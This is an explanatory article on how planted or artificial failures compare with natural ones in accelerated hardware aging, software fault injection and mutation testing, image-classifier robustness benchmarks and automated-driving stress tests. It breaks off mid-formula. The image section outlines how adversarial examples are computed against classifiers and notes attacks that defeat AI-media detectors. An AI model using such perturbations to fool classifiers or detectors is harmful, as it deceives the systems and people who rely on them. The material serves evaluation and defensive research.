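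Plastics often age through several processes at once. UL Prospector's *The Problem of Confounded Mechanisms In Accelerated Aging* (2015) warns that heating a plastic close to a transition temperature, such as the one at which it softens, can speed up some of these processes far more than the usual models predict.

The samples may also be unrepresentative. Engineers often have to test prototypes, which skilled staff may have built by hand from selected parts. A prototype battery might have none of the stray metal particles that get into cells on a production line, and an acceleration factor can't correct for a defect that is missing from the samples.

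### How engineers check the result

Escobar and Meeker's first guideline is that the test must produce the same failure mode as the field. Matching modes is not quite enough, because two products can fail in the same way for different reasons, so engineers also need to open the failed parts and find the cause. In the two-mechanism example, they would find damage from A in the tested products and damage from B in those customers returned. This check is cheap and direct, but a new product has no returns to compare with.

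Testing at several stress levels can reveal a change of mechanism earlier. *Activation Energy*, a reference page for the semiconductor industry, explains that if a single mechanism causes the failures, plotting the logarithm of median life against 1/T gives a straight line with slope Ea/k. Engineers can then calculate the activation energy from the slope instead of assuming it. A bend or break in the line suggests that a different mechanism has taken over.

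The change from one mechanism to the other may occur at a temperature where testing would take too long. In the example, A and B take equally long at about 79 °C, where a product lasts around 23,000 hours, or more than two and a half years. Results from tests at 85 °C, 105 °C and 125 °C would all fall on a straight line with the slope for A. Escobar and Meeker point out more generally that test data can usually reveal only the most serious faults in a model, and tend to provide no useful information about conditions close to normal use. A straight line is good evidence that one mechanism dominates over the temperatures tested, but much weaker evidence about what will happen 45 °C below the lowest of them.

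Engineers can reduce the gap by also testing under milder conditions. Escobar and Meeker describe an electronic device meant for use at 10 °C. In its test, 14 of 15 units failed at 80 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, 10 of 100 at 40 °C and none of 30 at 10 °C. Putting most of the units at 40 °C was sensible, since failures are rarer there and the results are more informative about normal use. The 30 units at 10 °C add little because, by the 3/n rule, seeing no failures among them is compatible with a failure chance of almost 10% over the length of the test.

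Another way to get closer to normal use is to measure wear before anything fails. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on the reliability of American defence systems, says that measurements of degradation often yield more information from the same number of units and relate more directly to the failure mechanism. In the example, when A breaks the product after 500 hours at 125 °C, B has had a tenth of the time it needs to cause a failure. If engineers can measure B's damage separately at that point, they can estimate B's own acceleration factor without waiting for it to break the product. But they have to know that B exists and what to measure.

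The strongest check on an accelerated test is to compare its predictions with products that have aged naturally. In the 1960s, Bell Laboratories developed a lead-acid battery called the Round Cell to provide backup power for telephone networks. Accelerated tests predicted how quickly the positive grid, the metal frame inside the cell, would corrode and grow, which normally ends such a battery's life. Cannone, Cantor and Feder report in *Performance and Lifetime Comparisons of the Round Cell, Rectangular Flooded Cells* that measurements on cells removed after up to 23 years of service matched the predictions. Of more than 14,000 cells tested in the field, at most 19 had fallen below 80% of their capacity, the industry's definition of failure.

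Developers of the cell were among the authors, and the number of cells available for the grid measurements was limited. The result is still impressive. The field sample probably favoured bad batteries, since customers often asked for tests because something looked wrong. The tests had accelerated the one slow, well-understood mechanism that limited the cell's life. The National Research Council considers life tests most useful when one failure mode dominates and depends on a single type of stress, which is why engineers usually apply them to components rather than whole systems.

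A sealed type of lead-acid battery, with the same basic chemistry, did much worse. *Can a Lead Acid Battery User Achieve Guaranteed Battery Performance* puts its useful life at 7 to 8 years, based on two decades of tests on tens of thousands of cells, while manufacturers typically marketed it for 10 to 20. Optimistic marketing may explain some of the difference, so this isn't clear evidence that accelerated tests failed, but it shows why a buyer would want field data before trusting a predicted life.

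### Tests that only look for weak points

Engineers run a highly accelerated life test, or HALT, while they are still designing a product. They expose the product to rising heat and vibration, separately and together, and to rapid swings in temperature until something breaks, then find the cause and decide whether to change the design. Despite its name, the test does not measure how long the product will last. The National Research Council explains that the conditions deliberately exceed the limits within which the product would fail in its ordinary ways, and that the results are not meant for assessing reliability.

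A HALT is a poor basis for estimating failure rates. Estimating life from a test requires a model that links time under stress to time in use, and there is seldom a credible one when several extreme stresses change at once. Knowing how often each condition arises in use might help with dangerous situations on the road, but it would help little here because customers may never expose the product to anything like the test. Engineers also change the design in response to what they find, so any rate would apply to a version that will not be sold. Meeker and colleagues list predicting life from a HALT among the pitfalls of accelerated testing.

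Engineers disagree about how many stresses a test should combine. Klyatis (2011), in *Why Current Types of Accelerated Stress Testing Cannot Help to Accurately Predict*, argues that tests with only one to three stresses change the way a product degrades, because real use involves many more. Porter recommends applying every source of stress at once in random combinations, since the most common warranty problem is an unanticipated failure. Both arguments are reasonable, but each added stress makes it harder to justify a calculation of how long the product will last in normal use. Porter's approach is better for finding unexpected failures, while a simple test of one known mechanism is more trustworthy for predicting life, provided that mechanism is the one that will wear the product out.

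A HALT failure may be impossible in normal use even when its cause is clear. Escobar and Meeker cite a company that made a costly effort to remove a failure mode that would never have occurred outside the test. They advise engineers to establish whether a failure could happen in actual use before redesigning anything. A cheap fix may be worth making without knowing this, but an expensive one is hard to justify unless engineers can show that customers would otherwise encounter the failure.

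## Software: planted bugs compared with real ones

Software does not wear out, so heat and vibration will not reveal its bugs any sooner. A bug is present from the day somebody writes it, but years may pass before an input triggers it. Testers who don't want to wait plant bugs for two purposes, much as AI researchers train flaws into models.

In fault injection, testers put a fault into one component to see whether the rest of the system copes. *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors* (Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which researchers planted faults in the database program PostgreSQL. A database should stop at once when something goes wrong, instead of carrying on with corrupted data. The researchers found that PostgreSQL's transaction mechanism, which makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all, reduced violations of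 this rule from 7% to 2%.

Programmers use mutation testing to check how well their tests detect bugs. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. The programmers run all their tests, known as the test suite, on every mutant. The share of mutants that the suite detects is its mutation score.

Mutation testing and fault injection need planted bugs to resemble real ones in different ways. Mutation testing assumes that a test suite that catches more mutants also catches more real bugs. Fault injection mostly supports claims about the effects of bugs and how to remedy them, so its planted bugs have to disrupt the system as real ones would.

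### From a fault to a failure

Software engineers call the defect in the code a fault, the incorrect internal state it produces an error, and the resulting wrong behaviour a failure. Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, in *Field Studies on Resilience*, give a real example from the text editor Vim. Users can write their own functions for Vim, and the editor displays a complaint if a function has no name. It should not complain when it is merely skipping over a command without carrying it out. In simplified form, the code before and after the repair was:

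```
if (name_missing)                  /* faulty   */
if (name_missing && !skipping)     /* repaired */
```

The fault is the missing second half of the condition. It has no effect when the function has a name or when Vim is carrying out the command. When the name is missing and Vim is skipping the command, the program takes the wrong branch, which is the error. The user then sees the message "Function name required", which is the failure. A test with a named function would run the faulty line and still pass.

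A tester could imitate this bug by deleting half the condition, forcing the program into the wrong branch, or displaying the message directly. Deleting the condition reproduces the whole failure mechanism, but the tester has to find an input that triggers the fault. Forcing the wrong branch is quicker, but the tester has to know which errors real faults produce.

### Copying the bugs that programmers write

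Christmansson and Chillarege (1996), in *Generation of an Error Set that Emulates Software Faults*, used records of bugs in a large IBM operating system to decide which errors to inject, where, and under what conditions. This links the injected errors to natural faults, but only if the injection tool can produce the errors chosen from the records.

In *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection*, Madeira, Costa and Vieira (2000) compared real software faults with those they could produce using Xception, a tool that alters memory and processor registers while a program runs. They could not emulate about 44% of the faults. Lanzaro and colleagues explain that flipping individual bits, a technique engineers first developed to imitate hardware faults, is unsuitable for bugs that involve several statements or complex data structures. In a second experiment, Madeira and colleagues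 injected errors according to a set of rules. These errors had strong effects on the system, apparently because of their triggers, the conditions that determined when each error was injected. A tester can therefore choose a realistic error and still exaggerate its consequences by triggering it at the wrong moment or too often.

The alternative is to change the code itself. Duraes and Madeira (2006), in *Emulation of Software Faults*, based a method for doing this on real bugs. They collected 668 faults from 12 open-source programs, including Vim and the core of the Linux operating system, by reading the repairs that developers had issued after release to see what had been wrong. Code was missing in 64% of the faults, wrong in 33%, and unnecessary in under 3%.

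Only twelve types of fault accounted for half of the total. The most common, at 10%, was a missing "if" together with the statements it should have controlled, followed by a missing function call at 9%. Missing conditions like the one in Vim came third, at 8%.

Duraes and colleagues compared the broad classes of fault with those that Christmansson and Chillarege had found, leaving out faults of timing:

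| Class of fault | 12 open-source programs | Christmansson and Chillarege |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing assignment of a value | 21% | 22% |
| Wrong or missing check | 25% | 17% |
| Mistake in how components interact | 7% | 8% |
| Wrong or missing part of an algorithm | 40% | 43% |
| Larger missing or wrong capability | 6% | 9% |

The two studies looked at very different software, a decade apart, so the similarity is good evidence that programmers make much the same mistakes everywhere. One exception is Joe, another text editor, where 45% of the 78 faults were in checks. But a tester who knows nothing about a particular program's bugs can at least start from a realistic mixture of faults.

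### Bugs that survive testing

Planted bugs can be unrepresentative even when the mixture of bug types is realistic. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013) reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems, using Duraes and Madeira's method. Up to 72% of the planted faults were not representative of the bugs that remain in released software, because regression tests consistently caught them. Developers rerun these tests after a change to check that everything still works.

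This is a sensible criterion for fault injection, which is meant to show how a system will cope with bugs in service. A bug that the developers' tests always catch will not be in service. The bugs that reach users are a filtered sample of the bugs that programmers write, and the filter removes the obvious ones. Suppose programmers write 1,000 bugs of two kinds:

| | Bugs written | Chance that testing catches each | Bugs left after testing |
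|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious bugs | 900 | 99% | 9 |
| Hidden bugs | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Obvious bugs make up 90% of those written but only 15% of those left after testing. Suppose a safety mechanism contains the damage from 80% of obvious bugs, which tend to crash a component immediately, but only 20% of hidden ones, which quietly corrupt data. It will then contain 74% of bugs planted in the proportions in which programmers write them, but only 29% of the bugs that users encounter after testing. The test would greatly overstate the protection even if every planted bug were an exact copy of a real one.

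The same filter applies in other industries. For example, a metal particle large enough to detect in a battery factory would be a poor stand-in for the particles that cause fires once batteries are in use.

How much the filter matters depends on the program and its tests. In an earlier study, *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010) planted over 40,000 faults in one database system and ran its test suite some two million times in total. They judged that testing would realistically have caught only 15% of the faults. The later study's 72% is its highest figure, so it would be wrong to assume that most planted faults are always useless.

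Surviving the tests is also only a minimum requirement. A fault in code that nobody runs will survive any test suite, but it will never cause a failure. A planted fault can also be as hard to detect as a natural one without doing the same damage.

Testers can improve their sample by choosing where to plant faults as well as which types to plant. The 2013 study found that representative faults were unevenly spread across a system's files and functions. It proposes using machine learning to identify unsuitable faults and remove them before the experiments start, which also leaves fewer experiments to run. *A field data study on the use of software metrics* (2006) distributed faults according to each module's size and complexity, then compared the result with more than 350 bug reports. The distribution was realistic for modules of moderate size, but very large modules had fewer real bugs than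 the method predicted.

Collections of real bugs have gaps too. Duraes and colleagues had to leave out timing faults because the repairs they read contained no information about them. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, describes concurrency faults as a significant part of the faults in complex software. These faults arise when activities running at the same time interfere with one another. They may appear only when two events happen in an unlucky order, so one would expect testing to miss them. A set of planted faults that matched the open-source repairs perfectly would include none of them.

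### Comparing the damage

Researchers can also compare the effects of faults instead of the faults themselves. This is particularly useful for components from outside suppliers, because testers often can't change the code. They instead corrupt the data that a component returns to the rest of the system, for example by flipping a bit or supplying an error code. Every such injection produces an error, whereas many faults planted in code have no noticeable effect.

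Lanzaro and colleagues checked whether these injected errors look like the results of faulty code. They planted faults in three widely used software libraries and recorded every piece of shared data that came out wrong. The faults corrupted more data than the single bits or bytes that testers usually alter. When a faulty library returned an error code, it had almost always corrupted memory as well. A tester who injects only the error code therefore gives the system an easier problem than a real bug would. However, the library faults were also planted, although their types came from field data. The experiment shows that injected errors differ from the effects of more realistic planted faults, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with natural failures.

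In *Do Injected Faults Cause Real Failures?*, Kikuchi, Yoshimura and colleagues (2014) compared real Linux crashes with crashes caused by injected faults. They collected 43,742 logs of real crashes from a repository run by Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux. They then injected 50,000 faults into the Linux file system, the part that stores and retrieves files, and ran a set of tasks 71,470 times to produce crashes.

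The researchers compared the two sets of crashes by their signatures in the crash logs, using the immediate cause of the crash, the system call involved (the program's request to the operating system) and the module that crashed. They tentatively concluded that the crashes from injected faults did not represent the real ones.

Kikuchi and colleagues suggest that either the faults or the tasks were unrealistic. Even if the planted faults had been perfect copies of real bugs, the tasks alone could have made the mixture of crashes wrong. For example, if half the faults were in code that runs only when a disk is full, and the tasks never filled a disk, that half could not cause a crash. Only better tasks would solve that problem. The choice of the file system also matters, because the crashed modules can be fairly compared only with those from real crashes that also began in the file system.

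Crash signatures are still a stricter check than fault types, because they reflect the fault, the conditions that triggered it and how the error spread. But they are limited as evidence about cause, because two different bugs can crash the same module in the same way, and a bug that silently corrupts a file leaves no crash log.

### Whether mutants can rank test suites

In mutation testing, planted bugs only have to separate good test suites from bad ones, so they don't have to cause realistic crashes. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) examined this in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* using Space, a European Space Agency program of about 5,900 lines with 38 real faults found during testing and use. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each and ran them on the faulty versions and on a tenth of the possible mutants. On average, a suite caught 77% of the real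 faults and 75% of the mutants.

Andrews and colleagues did the same with seven small programs containing faults that people had planted by hand and tried to make realistic. On average, the test suites caught a share of these faults 22 percentage points lower than their share of the mutants. The researchers concluded that hand-planted faults are harder to detect than real ones and make testing methods look worse than they are.

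The hand-planted faults may have been harder to detect because of how they were selected. The researchers who created the collection discarded about 38% of the suggested faults because 350 or more tests detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. The real faults in Space, however, included some that testing had caught. For a researcher who cares only about the bugs that remain after testing, the hand-planted faults might be the better stand-in. The evidence from Space can't settle this, because it comes from one program and the researchers did not separate the faults that testing found from those that users found.

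Even when the average scores match, the test suites that catch the most mutants may not be the ones that catch the most real faults. Namin and Kakarla later repeated the Space experiment with another mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between suites' scores on mutants and on real faults.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) describe that replication in a much larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They used 357 real faults from five open-source programs with 321,000 lines of code, and generated 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without the test that exposed the fault. If adding that test also led the suite to detect at least one more mutant, they counted the fault as coupled to the mutants. They found that 73% of the faults were coupled.

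Stronger or additional rules for making mutants would have helped with about a third of the remaining 27% of faults. Just and colleagues could find no suitable rule for the other 63, which were 17% of all the faults. In 37 of those 63, the algorithm itself was wrong, and the developers had to modify or rewrite it. Changing a single symbol can't reproduce that kind of fault, because a programmer who misunderstands a problem can write code in which every individual line looks reasonable.

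The figure of 73% is also partly due to code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run. A test that reaches new code will usually detect many new mutants there. When the added test reached new code, the mutation score rose in 94% of cases, with 28 more mutants detected on average. When it did not, the score rose in only 59% of cases, with an average of two more mutants detected. Bugs like the one in Vim, where ordinary tests already run the faulty line, belong to this second, harder group.

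Just and colleagues then used software to generate about 35,000 test suites and compared those that caught a given real fault with those that missed it. They counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores. Depending on the program, a suite that caught the fault had about a 66% to 81% chance of scoring higher than one that missed it (50% would mean no relationship). Mutation scores therefore help identify the better suite, more than coverage does, but they will often rank two suites in the wrong order.

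The number of tests in a suite complicates the comparison, because larger suites tend to catch more mutants and more real faults. The two scores can therefore rise together even if the mutant score adds no information beyond the number of tests. Andrews and colleagues avoided this by giving every suite 100 tests. In the later study, the generated suites averaged 68 tests with one tool and almost 48,000 with another. Size can't explain everything, because the tool with the largest suites caught a real fault less than 1% of the time. But a correlation across suites of such different sizes is likely to overstate how well mutants would rank suites of equal size.

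Some mutants are useless for ranking test suites of any size because no test can detect them. *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. If a tool changes its "less than" to "less than or equal to", the function still gives the same results, because when the numbers are equal it doesn't matter which one it returns.

Most other mutants have little to do with any particular real bug. *iBiR* (2023) presents a tool that uses bug reports to choose where to plant bugs. It searches the program for code that matches a report's wording, then applies common bug repairs there in reverse. In a test with 280 real faults and 100 planted bugs for each, the tool produced bugs coupled to the real one in about 36% of cases, compared with less than 4% for ordinary mutation.

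The gap between 4% and 73% comes partly from how the studies searched. Just and colleagues made an average of about 640 mutants per fault, and only in the parts of the program that the repair had changed. They counted a fault as coupled if just one test exposed both the fault and an additional mutant. In *iBiR*, a planted bug counts as coupled only if every test that detects it also detects the real fault. Both results can be true, because a real bug may have a close match among hundreds of mutants but none in a random handful.

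The difference matters when the sample of mutants is small. With 100 planted bugs per fault, scores from *iBiR* distinguished test suites that caught the real fault from those that missed it, while scores from ordinary mutants did not. But *iBiR* needs a bug report to start from, so someone must already have noticed the natural failure. It can supply more bugs like those users have reported, which helps in comparing test methods, but it is less useful for checking whether a suite would catch a kind of bug nobody has reported.

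## Image classifiers: artificial distortions compared with natural change

An image classifier is an AI model that assigns a label, such as "goldfish" or "school bus", to a picture. Its behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights learned in training, so a tester can't plant a realistic bug by deleting a condition from its code. Most testers change the pictures instead of the model. Much of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs showing 1,000 kinds of object.

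### Computed changes, distortions and new photographs

A classifier gives every possible label a probability and chooses the label with the highest. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would lower the probability of the correct label. An attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers this probability, recalculates and repeats, keeping the total change to each pixel within a fixed limit. The resulting picture is called an adversarial example. In some tests in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) set the limit at 2 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, too little for most people to notice.

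Such small changes work because they all push the classifier's output in the same direction. A simple classifier might multiply each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight and add up the results, with weights that are equal in size but some positive and some negative. Random changes of 2 units per pixel mostly cancel out. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change according to the sign of its weight, the changes add up and move the total nearly 390 times as far as random changes typically would (the square root of 150,000). Real classifiers are more complicated, but the same effect helps to explain why ordinary camera noise almost never produces an adversarial example.

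ImageNet-C, the best-known collection of artificial distortions, alters ImageNet's test photographs in 15 ways, each at five strengths, including noise, blur, simulated fog and JPEG compression. Every model is tested on the same distorted pictures, so the distortions don't have to be calculated for each model.

Researchers can also take or collect new photographs and leave them unmodified. For ImageNetV2, they repeated the process that produced ImageNet's test set. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in varied scenes. A mistake on one of these pictures comes closest to a natural failure, because nobody altered the picture to cause it.

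The way researchers select photographs can still make the failure rate meaningless. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs that people usually recognise, but its makers kept only those that a common classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Researchers select difficult prompts for chat models in a similar way. Taori and colleagues found that, among models better than ResNet-50, each percentage point gained on ordinary photographs came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so the set was hard mainly for ResNet-50.

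### The large comparison of 2020

By 2020, researchers had many training methods that reduced errors on distorted pictures. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings to find out whether these methods also helped with unmodified photographs. These included 78 standard models and 86 that researchers had tried to make more robust, for example by training them on noisy or adversarial images.

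A model that does well on new photographs may simply be a better classifier. To allow for this, Taori and colleagues plotted each standard model's accuracy on the original photographs against its accuracy on the new ones and fitted a line. The line gives β(x), the accuracy on new photographs that one would expect from a model with accuracy x on the originals. A model's effective robustness is the difference between its actual and expected accuracy:

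effective robustness = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on original photographs)

The models and figures below are invented.

| | Original photographs | New photographs | Expected on new photographs | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model A | 70% | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Standard model B | 80% | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| B retrained on noisy images | 80% | 71% | 69% | +2 points |
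| B retrained on adversarial images | 70% | 62% | 58% | +4 points |

Model B is 11 points more accurate than model A on the new photographs, but neither has any effective robustness. Adversarial retraining gives B the most effective robustness but lowers its accuracy on the new photographs by 7 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured how much a method changes a model's accuracy on the new photographs, which they called relative robustness. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

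They found that most methods gave little or no effective robustness on unmodified photographs. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial distortions, and at −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial examples. Training on much more data helped most consistently, but only slightly. The best such model, which used a collection of 300 million images, reduced the fall in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

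Adversarial training did help in one respect. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the frame it handled worst in each short run of nearly identical video frames. On one set of videos, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ResNet-50 itself, so a user would still have been better off with the ordinary model.

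Better classifiers tend to score higher on both distorted pictures and new photographs. The low correlations don't reflect this shared advantage because effective robustness deliberately removes it. For standard models, accuracy on the original photographs predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so a buyer could have ranked those models without testing them on distorted pictures.

### When artificial distortions carry over

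Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the claim that robustness to artificial distortions does not help with natural change. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and 30,000 pictures of ImageNet objects in other styles, such as paintings, toys and embroidery. They then trained ResNet-50 with two methods together. AugMix mixes simple changes to a picture, such as shifting it or reducing its range of colours. DeepAugment passes the picture through a second network that the researchers have randomly disrupted.

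| Pictures | Errors, standard ResNet-50 | Errors, with both methods |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet photographs | 23.9% | 24.2% |
| Artificial blur | 65% | 45% |
| Real blur | 58.7% | 51.7% |
| Other artistic styles | 63.9% | 53.2% |

Errors on the original photographs did not fall, so a general gain in accuracy can't explain the other improvements. This is strong evidence that a remedy for artificial distortion can also help with natural change, although errors fell by 20 points on artificial blur and only 7 on real blur. Taori and colleagues accepted that the combination worked on artistic styles, where they calculated an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

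The same kinds of training did little to help with other natural changes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in North America. When they tested a standard model on shopfronts in France, its error rate roughly doubled, to 56.7%. With various kinds of artificial training, the error rate in France was between 55.4% and 59.3%. French shops look different because of their architecture, and training on blurred or noisy images does not teach a model about architecture.

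Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They trained classifiers on small images with 512 combinations of simple changes, and used a neural network's internal features to measure how closely the training changes resembled each test distortion. For 12 of 15 distortions, greater similarity was clearly associated with fewer errors. For example, models trained on overlaid, shifted copies of pictures, which look like blur, did much better on motion blur, although none had trained on motion blur itself. Training with colour changes did not help in this way.

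Mintun and colleagues then created distortions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Training methods that had done well on ImageNet-C lost much of their advantage on the new ones, though some still helped. The researchers did not test unmodified photographs, so applying their explanation to natural change is an inference, though a plausible one. Artificial blur resembles real blur, and training that disrupts texture resembles a change of artistic style. ImageNetV2, however, was an attempt to reproduce the original test set, so there is little reason to expect its photographs to contain more noise or blur than the originals.

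The natural test sets have faults too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that much of the fall in accuracy on ImageNetV2 came from statistical bias in how its makers selected the photographs. Correcting for this bias reduced the fall from 11–14 percentage points to 3.6.

### What recent studies show

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that artificial distortions can stand in for some natural changes, but that researchers have to check each distortion against real pictures rather than rely on its name. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on. They compared the models' scores on artificially distorted pictures with their scores on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night.

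| Artificial distortion | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial distortions are a reliable proxy overall. That seems too generous, because these are raw scores, and some of the agreement probably comes from better models doing better everywhere. The weak result for fog is more informative, since even this general effect did not produce a strong correlation. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, though with so few comparisons this could be a coincidence. Artificial snow worked well even though it doesn't look like real snow to people.

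Artificial distortions can also help testers decide which pictures to examine. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers on pictures that other researchers had photographed again from a screen or a paper print, varying the lighting and the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture (*Measurement Plasticity*, 2025). For each model, Wei and colleagues took the pictures it had originally classified correctly and ranked them by the probability it still gave the right label after artificial distortion. Under mild conditions, the riskiest 20% of pictures contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. When pictures were ranked by the model's confidence on the undistorted version instead, the figures were 58% and 36%. The distortions therefore improved the ranking, but over half the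 failures on prints were still among the pictures ranked as safer.

Average scores on artificial distortions are much less informative about failure rates. ImageNet-C's usual score gives its 15 distortions equal weight, but a traffic camera may be exposed to fog every week and to some of the others never. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that the ranking of models can also change with the strength of a distortion, which an average doesn't show. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of these models, which handle both pictures and text, and found that mild distortion could raise accuracy while making predictions less reliable.

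ImageNet-C has also become less useful for testing how a model copes with something unfamiliar. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that current models train on vast collections of web pictures, which already include blurred and compressed ones. They created six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other pictures. On these, the best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human volunteers. A model that handles blur well because it has seen a lot of blur is still useful to people who take blurred photographs, but its success is weak evidence about natural changes that were missing from its training data. The new distortions test unfamiliarity better, but few users will ever encounter them, and Mintun and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that success on one strange distortion carries over to a very different one.

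Adversarial training, a remedy for adversarial examples, may make other failures more common. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models, including CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, and versions of CLIP with additional adversarial training. The adversarially trained versions were 34% accurate on ImageNet-A and 32% accurate on photographs of objects carrying misleading written labels, worse than ordinary CLIP on both. SigLIP2, a newer family of models, did best overall. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues similarly found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 got 71.6% of real blurry photographs wrong, compared with 58.7% for the standard version.

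### When somebody wants the classifier to fail

Fog occurs regardless of how well a classifier handles it, whereas an attacker looks for pictures that the classifier handles badly and submits them. Suppose one picture in a billion triggers a certain flaw, and a service processes ten million pictures a day. The flaw will cause a failure by chance about once every 100 days, but an attacker who can compute such a picture can submit it a thousand times in an afternoon.

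A failure that an attacker causes is not natural, but it is still a failure in use. Where attackers exist, the worst case that a tester can find may be the one the system will meet. Taori and colleagues make this exception, calling adversarial examples "a genuine security problem" and saying that their results are no reason to stop studying such examples.

Fixes may also be less effective against attackers. Fixing the flaw behind half of all failures in fog will remove roughly half of those failures, but if a developer blocks the method behind half of all attacks, the attackers can switch to another. The new method may be as simple as the misleading labels in the photographs, since anyone can stick a piece of paper on an object without knowing anything about the model.

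An adversarial test has to match what attackers can do. Some tests assume that the attacker has a copy of the model and that the altered picture reaches the model unchanged, but websites often compress or resize uploads. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) studies detectors of AI-made media, which forgers have reason to defeat, and accounts for the changes that sharing platforms make to pictures when calculating the attack. Under these conditions, the detectors were substantially less robust than clean laboratory tests had suggested. The study also found single alterations that worked on many pictures, so a forger would not have to compute a new one for each picture.

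Even a test with a realistic attack measures only how likely an attempt is to succeed. The number of failures also depends on how many people try, which can change as soon as an attack becomes profitable or easy to copy. Engineers can weight a provoked car crash by how often the same situation occurs in traffic, but the frequency of attacks is not stable enough for this. A bank and a holiday-photo app could use the same classifier and have very different numbers of failures.

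## Automated driving: recovering natural crash rates from provoked crashes

Few drivers deliberately exploit an automated car's weaknesses to cause a crash. Researchers can use records of real driving to measure how often people brake hard or pull in too close. They can then provoke crashes in a simulator and use these frequencies to calculate how often those crashes would happen on the road.

### Why ordinary driving takes too long

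Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, put the average American driver's crash rate at about 1.9 per million miles. By the 3/n rule, an automated car would need to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it does no worse. Measuring its crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence would take about 30 crashes, or around 16 million miles at the human rate. Deaths are much rarer, so comparing death rates would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, according to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They add that road tests expose the public to the failures testers are looking for.

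Testing in a simulator is safe, but crashes are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as on real roads. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations of 2,000 km of natural highway driving for each of two automated cars. Neither car crashed or even encountered a close cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead.

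### Searching for a crash

One solution is to let a learning program control the surroundings and reward it for causing failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most likely path to a failure, and demonstrates it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the method to cars. Preferring likely paths makes sense because a search for any crash might produce one that would never happen on a real road.

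But the most likely crash may account for very little of the total risk. Suppose the most likely path to a crash occurs once in 10 million trips, and a thousand other paths each occur once in 20 million. The total crash rate is then about 1 in 20,000 trips, roughly 500 times the rate for the most likely path alone. A search that correctly finds that path therefore gives almost no information about the total rate.

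*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes that the car could not have avoided, and to rediscover the same types of failure. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced more varied failures. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that fixing bugs found by searching may improve safety less than fixing a smaller number of common bugs found by accumulating miles.

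Raw crash counts from hostile tests are also a poor basis for ranking cars. The platform in *VP-AutoTest* (2025) makes surrounding vehicles more aggressive when the tested car performs well. This finds a car's limits efficiently, but a better car faces a harder test, so two cars with the same number of crashes may differ greatly in safety.

### Weighting each crash

To estimate a rate, testers need to record how much more often the test produced each situation than real traffic would. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the test. After n test trips, the estimate is

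crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over crashes of p(x)/q(x)

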